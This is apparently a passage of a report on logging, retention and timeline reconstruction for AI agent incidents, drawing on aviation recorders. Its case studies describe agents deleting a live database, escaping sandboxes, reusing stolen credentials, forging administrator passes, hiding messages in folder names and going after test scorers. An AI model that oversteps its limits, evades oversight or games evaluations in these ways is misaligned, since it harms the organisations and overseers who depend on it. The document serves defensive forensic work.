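Ezell and colleagues list what to keep but don't prescribe a format. With a few additions, a team could turn their list into a log entry that the scaffold writes for every tool call. Here is the entry the shop would have wanted for the command that deleted its customers table.

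| Field | Entry at 14:02 | Question the shop can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the command left and when the reply came back | Did the deletion come before the first failed log-in? |
| Run and parent run | Run 4417, which the engineer started; no parent run | Which attempt at which task did this, and did another agent start it? |
| Model and scaffold version | Exact versions, with seed and temperature | Did a recent update bring in the behaviour, and what should a replay use? |
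| Full input | System prompt, task, test error and everything else the model received | Could the agent have known that the database was live? |
| Reasoning | The text calling the database a disposable test copy | What reason did the agent give? |
| Call | The exact command and the address of the database | What did the agent ask for, and on which system? |
| Result | The database's reply that the command had succeeded | Did the command work, and what did the agent learn from the reply? |
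| Credential | The engineer's database account | Why did the database allow it? |
| Approval | None requested | Did anyone accept the risk? |
| State before and after | 8,214 customer accounts before; no table after | What did the shop lose? |

The recorded input has to be the exact text the model received. Saving the template and the files that went into it is not enough, because someone may edit a file later, and the scaffold may have shortened it before passing it to the model.

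The scaffold version and the system prompt can matter as much as the model. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its agents attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the agents used the scaffold and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the plain prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. An investigator couldn't tell these two setups apart from a log that recorded only the model's name. OpenAI's figure combines the effects of both changes, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold or the prompt contributed.

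The credential field should name the account but omit the password, since otherwise anyone who steals the log can also get into the database. Ezell and colleagues would also record how the agent gained access, for example whether the tool needed no log-in, the user or developer supplied the credential, or the agent made its own account. The OpenAI agents used strangers' credentials that they had found online, so a current list should include that possibility too.

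An approval doesn't always come from a person. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, another model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The entry should therefore identify who or what approved the call and include the text they saw. If the engineer had clicked "yes" on a message that mentioned only running a database command, she would not have knowingly approved deleting the customers table.

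The state is the hardest field to fill in. The scaffold receives only the database's reply, so the count of accounts has to come from the database itself. Copying the whole database before every command would take far too much time and storage, but a count and a reference to the latest backup would be enough for most commands.

The scaffold should write the first part of the entry before it sends the command and add the result afterwards. If it wrote nothing until the result came back, the log would have no record of a command that crashed the machine.

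### What OpenTelemetry records by default

A common starting point for a log format is OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation from start to end. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of a span's fields so that one program can read what another has logged.

By default, these logs leave out what the user, the model and the tools wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026, recommend that logging software capture instructions, inputs and outputs only if the developer opts in, because this text is often sensitive and large, costs money to store, and may be subject to privacy rules. Developers who opt in can put the text directly in the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing. For live systems with sensitive or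 bulky data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference in the span.

OpenTelemetry requires very little information in these spans. A span for a model call must name the operation and the provider, as well as the requested model if it is available. Recording the temperature is only recommended. A span for a tool call must name the operation and, if the call fails, the type of error. The tool's name is recommended, but the arguments and the result are both opt-in.

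With those defaults, the shop's record of 14:02 would show that an agent had used a database tool without an error. It would look the same as the record of a harmless query. The shop would have to find the command in the database's own log and match it to the agent by timestamp.

If the shop opts in, it also records the system prompt, the messages to and from the model, the exact command and the reply. Even then, OpenTelemetry defines no tool-call fields for the credential, the approval or the state before and after the call. The shop can add its own fields, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

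OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include an agent's name, version and identifier, each required only when available or applicable. The identifier refers to the agent, not the run, so twenty simultaneous runs of the shop's coding agent could all have the same one. A separate conversation identifier can tell them apart, but it is also required only when available.

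The conventions are still changing. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry gave their status as "Development", and it has since moved them to their own repository. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now lists fields for the name of a workflow, which can cover several agents, and for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. The token count doesn't reveal the content of that reasoning. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says that recording message content is still opt-in after the move, and considers this better than treating prompts as ordinary diagnostic text.

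This default is surely right for a chatbot that people consult about their health or marriage, but it removes the evidence investigators would look for first when an agent has permission to delete data. A team that keeps the standard logging settings may discover this only after an incident.

### Telling agents apart when they share a credential

The shop's database log records the deletion under the engineer's name. It uses the same name for work she does by hand and for anything another agent does with her password. If two agents had been running at 14:02, the log could not have shown which of them deleted the table.

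OpenAI had this problem on a far larger scale with the Artifactory credential its agents shared. The company knew the general risk, since it writes that one purpose of its network controls was to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility" into what a model did on the network. But it did not remove the shared credential from new workloads until July 5 and 6, after agents had taken over the service.

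The obvious remedy is to give each run its own credential, valid only while the run lasts, and to log which run received it. Investigators can then identify the run from the ordinary logs of a database or package service, even if the service wasn't designed with AI agents in mind. Where a service allows only one account, a team can put a gateway in front of it that checks which run each request comes from, records the run's identifier and passes the request on.

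Neither remedy is enough once agents share credentials. A credential identifies the run that received it, which may not be the run using it. OpenAI's agents posted working credentials on their message board, and agents in other runs used them. On July 19, some agents recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. Someone with a signing key can usually create passes under any name, and these agents used theirs to make new administrator passes, which the service accepted.

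It therefore helps to have another record that the agents can't influence. The machine that runs the sandboxes can log which container opened each connection and when. If the service's log and the machine's log list different runs for the same connection, an agent has borrowed or forged a credential. Comparing the logs can expose misuse that the service's log alone would miss, but the comparison is unreliable if the agents have also taken over the machine, as they did on July 19.

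The victim of an attack has even fewer records to work with. OpenAI's agents controlled Hugging Face's compromised servers through a public Hugging Face dataset. Every five seconds, a script on each server fetched a file of commands from the dataset, and it uploaded the results there too. In a network log, this would look like a Hugging Face server contacting Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators could trace the commands to the user account that had written them, but the account belonged to someone whose credential the agents had found. To link the account to a particular run, they would need the logs of the company operating the agents.

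### When one agent's output is another agent's input

Ezell and colleagues consider systems that contain several models and recommend keeping the logs of each one. In their example, one model writes answers and another checks them, so the developer has designed the two to work together and knows how they connect. OpenAI's agents, however, had separate tasks, and nobody had planned for them to communicate.

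The framework can describe what happened, but only one agent at a time. A note on the message board is an output in the transcript of the agent that wrote it and a contextual factor in the transcript of each agent that read it. The parent-run field doesn't link these transcripts, because none of these agents started another. If an investigator had only the transcript of an agent that picked up a Hugging Face credential from the board, they would see the agent take the credential from a package service, but not how the credential got there.

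When agents share storage, the log entry therefore also needs a field for the source of each input. This could be the file's address and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Investigators can then search for the run that wrote a file with the same fingerprint and trace information from agent to agent.

The source has to include the address as well as the contents. On the July message board, agents wrote their messages in folder names, so a team that had logged only file contents would have had no copy of the messages.

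## How can anyone decide in advance what to record and how long to keep it?

A record gets most of its value from questions that come up later, but someone has to decide whether to keep it before those questions are asked. The online shop can design a good log entry for a deleted table now that an agent has deleted one. Before then, nobody there had wondered whether an agent could tell a live database from a test copy, so nobody had a reason to save the text needed to answer that question.

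Investigators' questions are hard to guess in advance. While investigating the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI checked which tasks in ExploitGym its models had ever solved. Despite many attempts, the models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A company normally keeps such scores to measure how capable its models are, but here they helped to explain why agents had looked for a way out of their sandboxes.

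A team that can't keep everything should start with the records that exist only briefly and can't be recovered after an incident. These include the web page as it looked when the agent read it, the model's chain of thought, and the files in a temporary container. Saving the scaffold's old code or a supplier's invoice is less urgent, because the code is usually in version control and the supplier will have its own copy of the invoice.

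### Working back from plausible incidents

Security specialists call this preparation forensic readiness. *Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) says it should aim to collect as much credible evidence as possible and keep investigations inexpensive. Tan had judged a contest in which 13 participants analysed a computer that intruders had broken into. The intruders had spent about two hours on it, but the analysis took 40 hours on average and in some cases more than 80, not counting repairing the machine or searching for other compromised computers. Tan thought a single good lead, such as the time of an alarm, could halve an 80-hour search.

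Tan writes that "what is not logged is lost", but he also warns that logging everything produces an unmanageable mess. A business can choose what to record by following Robert Rowlingson's ten-step process from 2004. It first lists the situations in which it would need digital evidence, then works out where that evidence could come from and which of it to collect.

The shop might start with four situations:

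| Plausible incident | First question | Record that would answer it | When the shop would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes live data | Which run did it, and what did the agent take the database to be? | The transcript and the database's command log | Within minutes |
| A support agent sends one customer another customer's address | What had the agent read before it replied? | The exact text of every document it retrieved | Within weeks, if the customer complains |
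| An agent grants refunds it should refuse | When did this start, and what changed that day? | Every refund decision and every version of the system prompt | At the end of the quarter |
| An agent installs a package with malicious code in it | Which runs used the package? | The name, version and fingerprint of each installed package | Months later, when someone publishes a warning |

The last column determines the retention period, which is how long the shop keeps a record before deleting it. A week or two is enough for deleted tables, but the refund problem needs more than three months of records, and the malicious package may need far more. The exercise also identifies records that take almost no storage, such as old versions of a system prompt, which take up a few kilobytes. Without them, the shop may never learn what changed on the day the refunds went wrong.

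This method covers only the incidents somebody thought of. In early 2026, probably nobody planning what to record would have proposed keeping the folder names in a package service in case agents were using them to send messages. So a team also needs a rule that doesn't depend on predicting incidents. It can record whatever crosses the boundary between the agent and everything else, meaning the text that goes into the model, the text that comes out, every tool call with its result, and every network connection. An agent can't affect anything outside without crossing that boundary, so even an unexpected action should leave an entry. The folder names would have appeared in a full log of requests to the package service, but not in a log of installed packages.

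These entries come from different machines, whose clocks have to agree. If the database's clock runs four minutes behind the website's, a deletion made just after a customer's failed log-in can appear to come before it. Tan recommends synchronising all clocks and recording every time in Greenwich Mean Time. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Forensic Readiness Guide* extends the advice to security cameras and door-access systems.

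### What flight recorders missed

Aviation has spent about sixty years revising what it records and how long it keeps the recordings. Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and a cockpit voice recorder, which captures conversations, alarms and other cockpit sounds.

A United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, and a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. Investigators came to suspect the rudder in both accidents. Both data recorders had worked as designed, but neither had stored the rudder's position, so keeping their data for longer would not have helped. Investigators had to use other measurements to estimate how the rudder had moved, and took more than four years to settle on a probable cause for the second crash. In 1997, during that investigation, US regulators required recorders to store many more measurements,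 including the positions of the flight controls.

The usual problem with the voice recorder has been how little time it covers. It records in a loop, replacing the oldest sound with the newest. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, the loop lasted 30 minutes when these recorders came into use in 1966. US rules later required two hours and now require 25 hours on newly built aircraft.

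A recorder that loops works much better for crashes than for near misses. A crash usually cuts the recorder's power, which preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft still has power, and the recorder keeps overwriting the evidence until somebody switches it off. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. They descended to about 100 feet and flew over two aircraft as they aborted the landing. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. Investigators still identified several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the crew had seen, discussed or decided.

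This incident led the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, to recommend 25-hour recorders. Its *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) recommended them for existing aircraft as well as new ones. The FAA cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten their audio, and at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwritten audio between then and January 2024.

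On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 as it climbed out of Portland. The crew landed safely. Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) reports that the audio was lost because nobody pulled the recorder's circuit breaker after landing, and the maintenance team reached it at about the two-hour mark. The NTSB's chair told the Associated Press (2024) that without the recording, investigators could not fully understand the difficulties the crew had faced. For example, the pilots had been unable to hear each other after taking off their oxygen masks.

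The loop was short, and nobody stopped it. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) therefore recommends better airline procedures for saving the audio as well as longer recorders, since even a 25-hour loop eventually overwrites the audio if nobody stops it.

Even a perfect recording would not have explained why the door plug came off. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had opened it in the factory months before the flight and closed it again without the four bolts that hold it in place. The most important missing record was the removal form that Boeing's rules required workers to fill in, which would have prompted an inspection. Nobody filled it in, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the plug.

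At the shop, the equivalent would be a note of who pointed the settings file at the live database, and why. No transcript will contain this, but the shop can record it by keeping its settings and permissions in version control, which logs each change automatically, and requiring a sentence of explanation with every change.

Such records need to be kept much longer than transcripts. Boeing's procedure for removing parts had a documented history of problems going back at least ten years, and the NTSB found that the FAA's record systems could not identify recurring problems. CBS News listed a recommendation, made after the accident, to retain compliance and audit records older than five years.

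The FAA estimates that a 25-hour cockpit voice recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Fitting one to an existing aircraft could cost up to six times as much as installing it during production, according to industry estimates in AvioRadar's *FAA introduces 25 hour cockpit voice recorders*. The FAA's rule therefore covers only new aircraft, although PolicyRisk's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) notes that a 2024 law requires airlines to fit the recorders to many existing aircraft by 2030. Adding a missing field to a company's software logs is easier than refitting an aircraft, but the company gets that field only for future runs.

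### How much storage would it take?

Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a day and an average transcript takes up 8 MB. At about four characters per token, that is some two million tokens, which is a long run. The company keeps everything for 180 days:

- 10,000 runs × 8 MB = 80 GB a day
- 80 GB × 180 days = 14.4 TB

One large hard drive can hold that much. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the whole archive would cost $288 a month, so a company of this size can afford to keep its text in full.

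This estimate assumes that the scaffold stores each piece of text once. In a typical agent, every call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. If a run makes 200 calls while its transcript grows steadily to 8 MB, the average input is 4 MB, and saving every input in full takes 800 MB. The archive would grow a hundredfold, to 1,440 TB. The scaffold can avoid this by storing each message once and keeping, for every call, an ordered list of the messages it sent. If it shortens a message before sending it, it has to save the shortened version too. An investigator can then rebuild exactly what the model received.

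Copies of the agent's working environment are a different matter. Assume that a snapshot of the container's files and memory takes 5 GB:

- 10,000 runs × 5 GB = 50 TB a day
- 50 TB × 180 days = 9 PB

At the same price, this costs $180,000 a month, 625 times as much as the text. Few companies would pay that for records they will almost never open.

Several methods make snapshots affordable, but each leaves out different information. Most containers start from the same set of files, so a company can store that set once and save only the files each run changed. If a run changes 50 MB on average, 180 days of changes come to 90 TB. This method doesn't save the contents of memory, where a running program may hold a password or a half-finished command.

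If the company keeps a random one in a hundred of its full snapshots, the total also comes to 90 TB. Such a sample helps show what normal runs look like, but it is a poor way to prepare for an incident, because the chance of having the snapshot for any particular failed run is 1%. Even if the same failure occurred once a day for 180 days, there would be a 16% chance (0.99¹⁸⁰) that the sample had missed every case.

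The scaffold can instead take a snapshot just before a risky action, such as a delete command or the use of a new password. If 2% of runs trigger one snapshot each, the company has to keep 180 TB. The snapshot has to come before the command because a copy made afterwards would show the shop only that the table was gone.

A list of dangerous commands, like a list of plausible incidents, covers only what someone foresaw. A better trigger is any action that doesn't fit the purpose of the service. OpenAI's agents needed Artifactory only to fetch packages, so an alarm for any agent that wrote to it would probably have gone off on April 20, even if nobody had foreseen a message board.

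### How long before anyone notices?

A record helps only if somebody stops its deletion in time. The retention period therefore has to be longer than the discovery delay, which is the time between an event and someone realising that the records matter.

Agents wrote their first known file to OpenAI's Artifactory at 07:59 UTC on April 20, 2026. The alert that set off the main investigation came at 12:03 on July 19, 90 days and four hours later. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the retention period for these logs, but the effect of different periods is easy to work out:

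| Retention period | Oldest log entry left at the time of the alert | What investigators would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | June 19 | The April file, the first message board notes and the first unauthorised internet access |
| 60 days | May 20 | The April file and the first message board notes |
| 90 days | April 20, 12:03 | The April file, by four hours |
| 180 days | January 20 | Nothing in OpenAI's published timeline |

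Keeping records for only 30 days would have preserved the break-in but deleted much of the history behind it. Investigators could have followed the agents from Artifactory to Hugging Face, but they would have had little evidence of where the agents had learned to leave notes for one another. A retention limit deletes the oldest records first, and those are often the closest to the root cause.

OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage when it took the service offline on July 5, so some old files might have survived even after the log entries were gone. But agents had held administrator access by then and could have edited those files, which makes them weaker evidence than a separate log.

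The delay continued after the alert. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later and published its account of the April file on August 26, 128 days after the event. Somebody has to suspend deletion as soon as an investigation opens, or records will keep disappearing while people look for them.

The benefit of keeping records longer depends on how quickly incidents are discovered. Suppose a company discovers half of its incidents within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each further 30 days. If it deletes records after 30 days, it will lose the records of half its incidents before discovering them. With a 90-day period it will lose an eighth, and with a 180-day period one in 64. In the storage example, each extra month of text takes 2.4 TB and adds $48 to the monthly bill. Actual delays probably don't follow such a regular pattern. Quiet failures, such as a slow leak of customer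 data, may go unnoticed for a year, which would make long retention more valuable than this calculation suggests.

### Reasons to keep less

Text is cheap to store, but Tan worried that keeping it creates liability, because a log that helps a company investigate an incident can also help someone sue the company. He thought the right retention period could be anything from zero to seven years, depending on the law, the company's agreements and how much risk it is willing to take.

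For agents, privacy is usually the more serious concern. A support agent's transcripts contain whatever customers chose to tell it, and an office assistant's may contain an entire inbox. Ezell and colleagues suggest replacing the names of users and sessions with anonymous identifiers and including only redacted logs in incident reports. This helps, but the details in a letter about a divorce can identify its writer even after the name is removed.

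Transcripts also record secrets. The Hugging Face credentials on the agents' message board would have ended up in the transcript of every agent that read them, and a company that keeps those transcripts for six months is storing other people's passwords for that long. Leftover credentials can be dangerous. On July 19, agents used a leftover signing key to regain administrator access.

A scaffold can hide known secrets before it writes the log. If it replaces each password with a fingerprint, an investigator can still see that two runs used the same one. An ordinary fingerprint protects a long random password but not a phone number, because a single graphics card can compute the fingerprints of all ten billion ten-digit numbers within a minute and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this if the company stores the key away from the logs.

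Removing personal details can also remove evidence. If an agent sends a parcel to the wrong address because two customers have similar names, replacing both names in the log with random codes will hide the cause.

Even when records exist, the people who need them may not have access. In 2025, three separate faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic wrote in its September postmortem that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to identify and reproduce. Anthropic was probably right to have those controls. A company can make such controls less of an obstacle to investigations with an emergency procedure, in which two people approve access to a named set of records for a few hours and the system logs every record opened.

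Aviation has made longer recording more acceptable by limiting how recordings may be used. When commenters raised privacy concerns about 25-hour cockpit recorders during the rulemaking, AvioRadar reports, the FAA answered that federal law bars it from using the recordings to penalise crews. But the FAA has no control over a recording once the investigation has ended and the recorder has gone back to its owner. A company that logs its engineers' instructions to agents could similarly promise not to use them in performance reviews. Without that promise, engineers may start giving important instructions by phone, and the logs would miss them.

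### What contracts and laws require

A company that uses another company's model may be relying on records it doesn't control. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Providers revise these terms, so a company has to check its own contract. The provider's records also leave out what happened on the customer's side, such as the database's state before and after a command.

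Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered such agreements to approved customers in 2025. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. That seems right for deliberate misuse, but the rules do little about accidents, because an agent used by a trustworthy customer, such as a hospital, can still delete the wrong file.

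A customer that signs the agreement can still keep its own logs and should take responsibility for doing so. Those logs may lack the model's full chain of thought, because some providers show customers only a summary. If such a provider deletes the original, nobody will be able to read it after an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Once these rules apply, both the provider and the organisation using the system will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough to cover a delay like the one at OpenAI. But the rules won't cover most coding agents, and the Act's general wording about events doesn't require full transcripts, so a company could comply and still be unable to tell what its agent had read.

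EU data protection law, by contrast, forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, so "it might be useful one day" is a poor justification for storing a customer's messages. Forensic readiness offers a better one, because a table of plausible incidents shows which question investigators could use each record to answer and how long it might be before someone asks it.

### Choosing a combination

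A company can record everything and delete it quickly, as the voice recorder does. This requires no guesses about which runs will matter, and it suits bulky data. In the storage example, two days of full snapshots would take up 100 TB. But if people are slow to notice a problem, the records will already be gone, and near misses are the easiest problems to overlook.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or would do more harm, such as when agents help with financial decisions, use customers' accounts to make purchases, or view material about weapons. The result depends on how a company judges risk, and it is safer to rank runs by what the agent can reach than by its task. If OpenAI had ranked its runs by task, the hacking tests would have come at the top and a spreadsheet exercise near the bottom. Yet the agent that tried to reach the internet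 through Artifactory on May 8 was filling in a spreadsheet, and the first message board note came from an agent looking for a protein file. All of these agents could reach the same package service, so ranking by access would have given all of their records the same retention period.

They also recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. An extension can save only logs that have not already been deleted. OpenAI's first security alert about this activity came on June 27. With a 30-day period, halting deletion that day would have saved records back to May 28, but the first unauthorised internet access happened two days before that. With a 90-day period, it would have saved records back to March 29, including the April file.

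Any alert that a person investigates should also automatically suspend log deletion, both for the runs involved and for every shared service they touched. If preserving the logs had depended on the on-call staff who let the run continue on June 27, they would probably have let deletion continue too. Keeping another month of text costs very little and, unlike stopping an evaluation, doesn't delay work or annoy people. If the alert turns out to be false, someone can lift the suspension a few weeks later.

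A company can also delete the original and keep a reduced version. A redacted transcript may still show the order of commands, which is often enough to count how many earlier runs did the same thing. Investigators can use a file's fingerprint only to confirm that a file found later is identical to the one an agent read. If nobody finds the file, they can't learn its contents from the fingerprint.

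A reasonable policy for the company in the example would combine these methods. The company could keep full text for 180 days, with secrets removed and access restricted, and then keep redacted transcripts for a year or two. It could keep full snapshots for two days, or for 180 days if a trigger had required them. It could keep the history of prompts, settings and permissions for many years because that history is small. A hospital would want to keep full text for less time, and a company that tests agents' hacking skills would have good reason to keep it longer.

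### Staging a failure

A company can check its choices by staging a harmless incident. At the shop, one engineer would set up a copy of the system with invented customers and let an agent damage it. If the agent does no damage, she can send the destructive command through the scaffold herself, because the exercise tests the logs, not the agent.

A second engineer, who knows nothing about the setup, learns only that a customer can't log in. He may use the stored records and his normal access rights, but he may not open the container or ask the first engineer for help. He has two hours to answer these questions:

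- Which run caused the damage, and who started it?
- What exact command did the agent send, and with whose password?
- What had the agent read that could have told it the database was live?
- Had any earlier run tried the same thing?
- How many customer accounts did the shop lose?

He names the record that supports each answer, and the first engineer compares the answers with what happened. A blank means that a record is missing or that he isn't allowed to open it. A confident wrong answer is more worrying, because the shop would have fixed the wrong thing. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, he could not answer the second question from the agent's log.

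Some versions of the exercise should be harder. The first engineer can ask about a run from 100 days ago, to see whether its records still exist and whether anyone can still read them. She can stage a near miss in which the command fails, so no customer complains and only a log search would reveal it. She can phone the on-call person on a Saturday night, ask him to stop all deletion, and time how long it takes. Somebody from another team should sometimes choose the failure, since the people who designed the logs tend to pick incidents their logs can explain. The shop should repeat the basic exercise after every major update to the scaffold, because an update can drop a field from the log without causing an error.

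## How are huge logs turned into an account of what happened?

In an afternoon, an engineer at the online shop could read the transcript of the run that deleted the customers table. Hugging Face had to make sense of about 17,600 actions, and the outside investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts. Investigators follow much the same steps in each case. They copy the records, align their timestamps to a single clock, work out which entries belong to which run, and group the actions into episodes. Then they write a timeline, giving a source for every statement and noting any gaps in the records. One person can do this by hand for one transcript, but with 1,300, models have to do most of the reading and somebody has to check their output.

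### Copies first, then clocks

Investigators should work on copies, because sorting or repairing a file can change it. The shop computes a fingerprint of each original and stores the originals in a place that no agent's password can open. If anyone later doubts a line in the timeline, the shop can show that the source file's fingerprint hasn't changed.

A copy may also hold evidence that nobody has recognised yet. If OpenAI's responders had emptied the agents' account at Organization 1, the outside storage service, without copying it first, they would have destroyed the credentials that led them to contact Hugging Face.

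Third parties sometimes hold copies of the evidence too. During the break-in, a security vendor's automatic monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen files. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the vendor catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. This is a small part of the evidence, but it can be used to check OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts because neither company collected it.

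The next problem is that times in different logs may not match. Suppose the shop's transcript records the delete command at 14:03:10, while the database server's log records the deletion at 14:02:05. At face value, the table disappeared 65 seconds before the agent issued the command. An investigator might conclude that somebody else deleted it, and the database log would show the engineer's name because the agent was using her password.

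To compare the clocks, the investigator looks for an event that both machines recorded. Earlier in the run, the agent sent the database a harmless query. The sandbox's clock read 13:45:30.0 when the query left and 13:45:30.4 when the reply came back, and the server logged the query at 13:44:20.2. The server must have handled it between those two sandbox times, so the sandbox's clock was between 69.8 and 70.2 seconds fast. She can now correct the time of the command:

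- Command leaves the sandbox: 14:03:10 − 70 seconds = 14:02:00
- Server deletes the table: 14:02:05

The call therefore came five seconds before the deletion. The remaining uncertainty of 0.2 seconds is too small to reverse the order. If she had known the clock error only to within ten seconds, she could not have told from the times which event came first.

She has to shift every sandbox timestamp by the same amount, and should keep the original beside the corrected one in case somebody finds a better estimate of the offset. Clocks also drift, so it helps to repeat the comparison with an event after the deletion.

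Wijk and colleagues had a harder version of this problem because their transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them that recovering the times would take too long and use too much computing power. An investigator can still use the times of messages to narrow down when an action happened. If the board recorded posts from an agent at 09:10 and 09:25, whatever the agent did between the two posts happened in those 15 minutes.

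Wijk and colleagues reconstructed approximate times for the actions, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so they could test their method. Checking 20 calls is enough to reveal a consistent one-hour error, but could easily miss an error that affects one transcript in fifty.

### Which agent did it?

To join two logs, an investigator needs something that appears in both. The shop can match a line in the transcript to a line in the database log by account, container address, command text and corrected time. It should use several of these together, because two agents may share an account and send the same command within a minute of each other.

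The names that agents choose for themselves are less reliable. Wijk and colleagues kept seeing "PHASEONE" on the message board and thought it was a phase of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually used by an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They also weren't sure at first that each name always belonged to the same agent. Once they had a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that had written it, and they found that the names were mostly consistent. Exceptions included an agent that admitted to accidentally posting under another agent's name.

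Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it could see actions but not the runs that produced them. Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026), mostly describes what "the agent" did. OpenAI's transcripts later showed that about 700 agents had taken part. When hundreds of agents work through the same hijacked sandbox, the victim has little evidence to tell them apart.

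### From actions to episodes

According to the passage of the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face recovered the list of actions from logs left on an outside code sandbox that the agents were using as a base. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13.

Nobody can take in 17,600 actions, so Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Each cluster contains fewer than three actions on average, which still leaves far too many items for a readable story. The replay that Hugging Face published alongside the timeline also divides the actions into nine phases and two stages.

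At the shop, a cluster might begin with the agent reading the error message and include its commands to list the tables and count the rows in "customers", since all of these help it find out why the test failed. A workable rule is to group actions that occur in the same run, on the same system, for the same purpose and without a long pause between them. An investigator has to judge the purpose, so each cluster should link to the original actions to let anyone who disagrees regroup them.

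Actions are easier to count than the count is to interpret, because some actions do far more damage than others. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one uploaded dataset did more damage than thousands of failed commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals for the five days as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The third day, July 11, had 44% of the actions and was also the day of the break-in. But Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the intrusion's actions failed and led nowhere.

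A command can succeed without changing anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to Hugging Face's cloud services carried the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the service simulate an action instead of carrying it out. An analyst who sorted requests by name alone would have reported deletions that never happened. A timeline should therefore distinguish between attempted, simulated and completed actions. The shop needs the same distinction for its earlier near miss, in which the delete command timed out.

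Investigators can also easily mistake the start of a log for the start of an incident. Hugging Face's list begins on July 9 because the agents took over the outside sandbox that morning. But in May the agents had already discovered the idea of leaving one another notes, and they had started using that week's message boards on July 8.

### A source and a confidence for every line

Here is part of the shop's timeline after the clock correction:

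| Time | Statement | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month before | An engineer pointed the settings file at the live database | Her recollection | Medium |
| 13:50–13:53 | Unknown | No transcript entries, because the scaffold restarted | Gap |
| 14:01 | The agent described the database as a disposable test copy | Transcript | High |
| 14:02:00 | The agent sent the delete command | Transcript, minus 70 seconds | High |
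| 14:02:05 | The server deleted the table | Database log | High |
| 14:02 | The agent deleted the table because it took the database for a test copy | Inference from the 14:01 entry | Low until tested |

The gap gets its own line because readers would otherwise assume that the agent was idle for three minutes. The shop can also use other logs to narrow down what the agent might have done during the gap. If the database log contains no commands from the agent's account between 13:50 and 13:53, the agent didn't touch the database then, though it may have done something elsewhere.

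The last line is listed separately because it is easy to merge with the line about the test copy, but the shop has not yet tested whether that belief led to the deletion.

In their account of the July break-in, Wijk and colleagues suspect that something external killed the agents that stopped together around 01:30 on July 12, but they label this a guess. They suspect this because two batches of agents with different start times stopped together, and the agents hadn't been discussing a moment when their budgets would run out. They say they didn't examine the ends of those transcripts. The security vendor's records fit the estimated time quite well, since the last upload to the two repositories came at 01:38:36. That timestamp doesn't explain why the agents stopped, but it comes from a clock that neither OpenAI nor the investigators controlled.

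Motive is harder to establish from actions. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but called this a belief. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chain of thought, concluded that the agents cared more about how the scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. The commands on Hugging Face's servers would have looked much the same either way, so an investigator with only a log of actions should have low confidence in any statement about motive.

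Sometimes two good sources disagree. According to OpenAI's report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones. The counts may refer to different things, or one may be wrong. Until somebody checks the transcript, a timeline should include both numbers with their sources.

### When hosted models refuse the evidence

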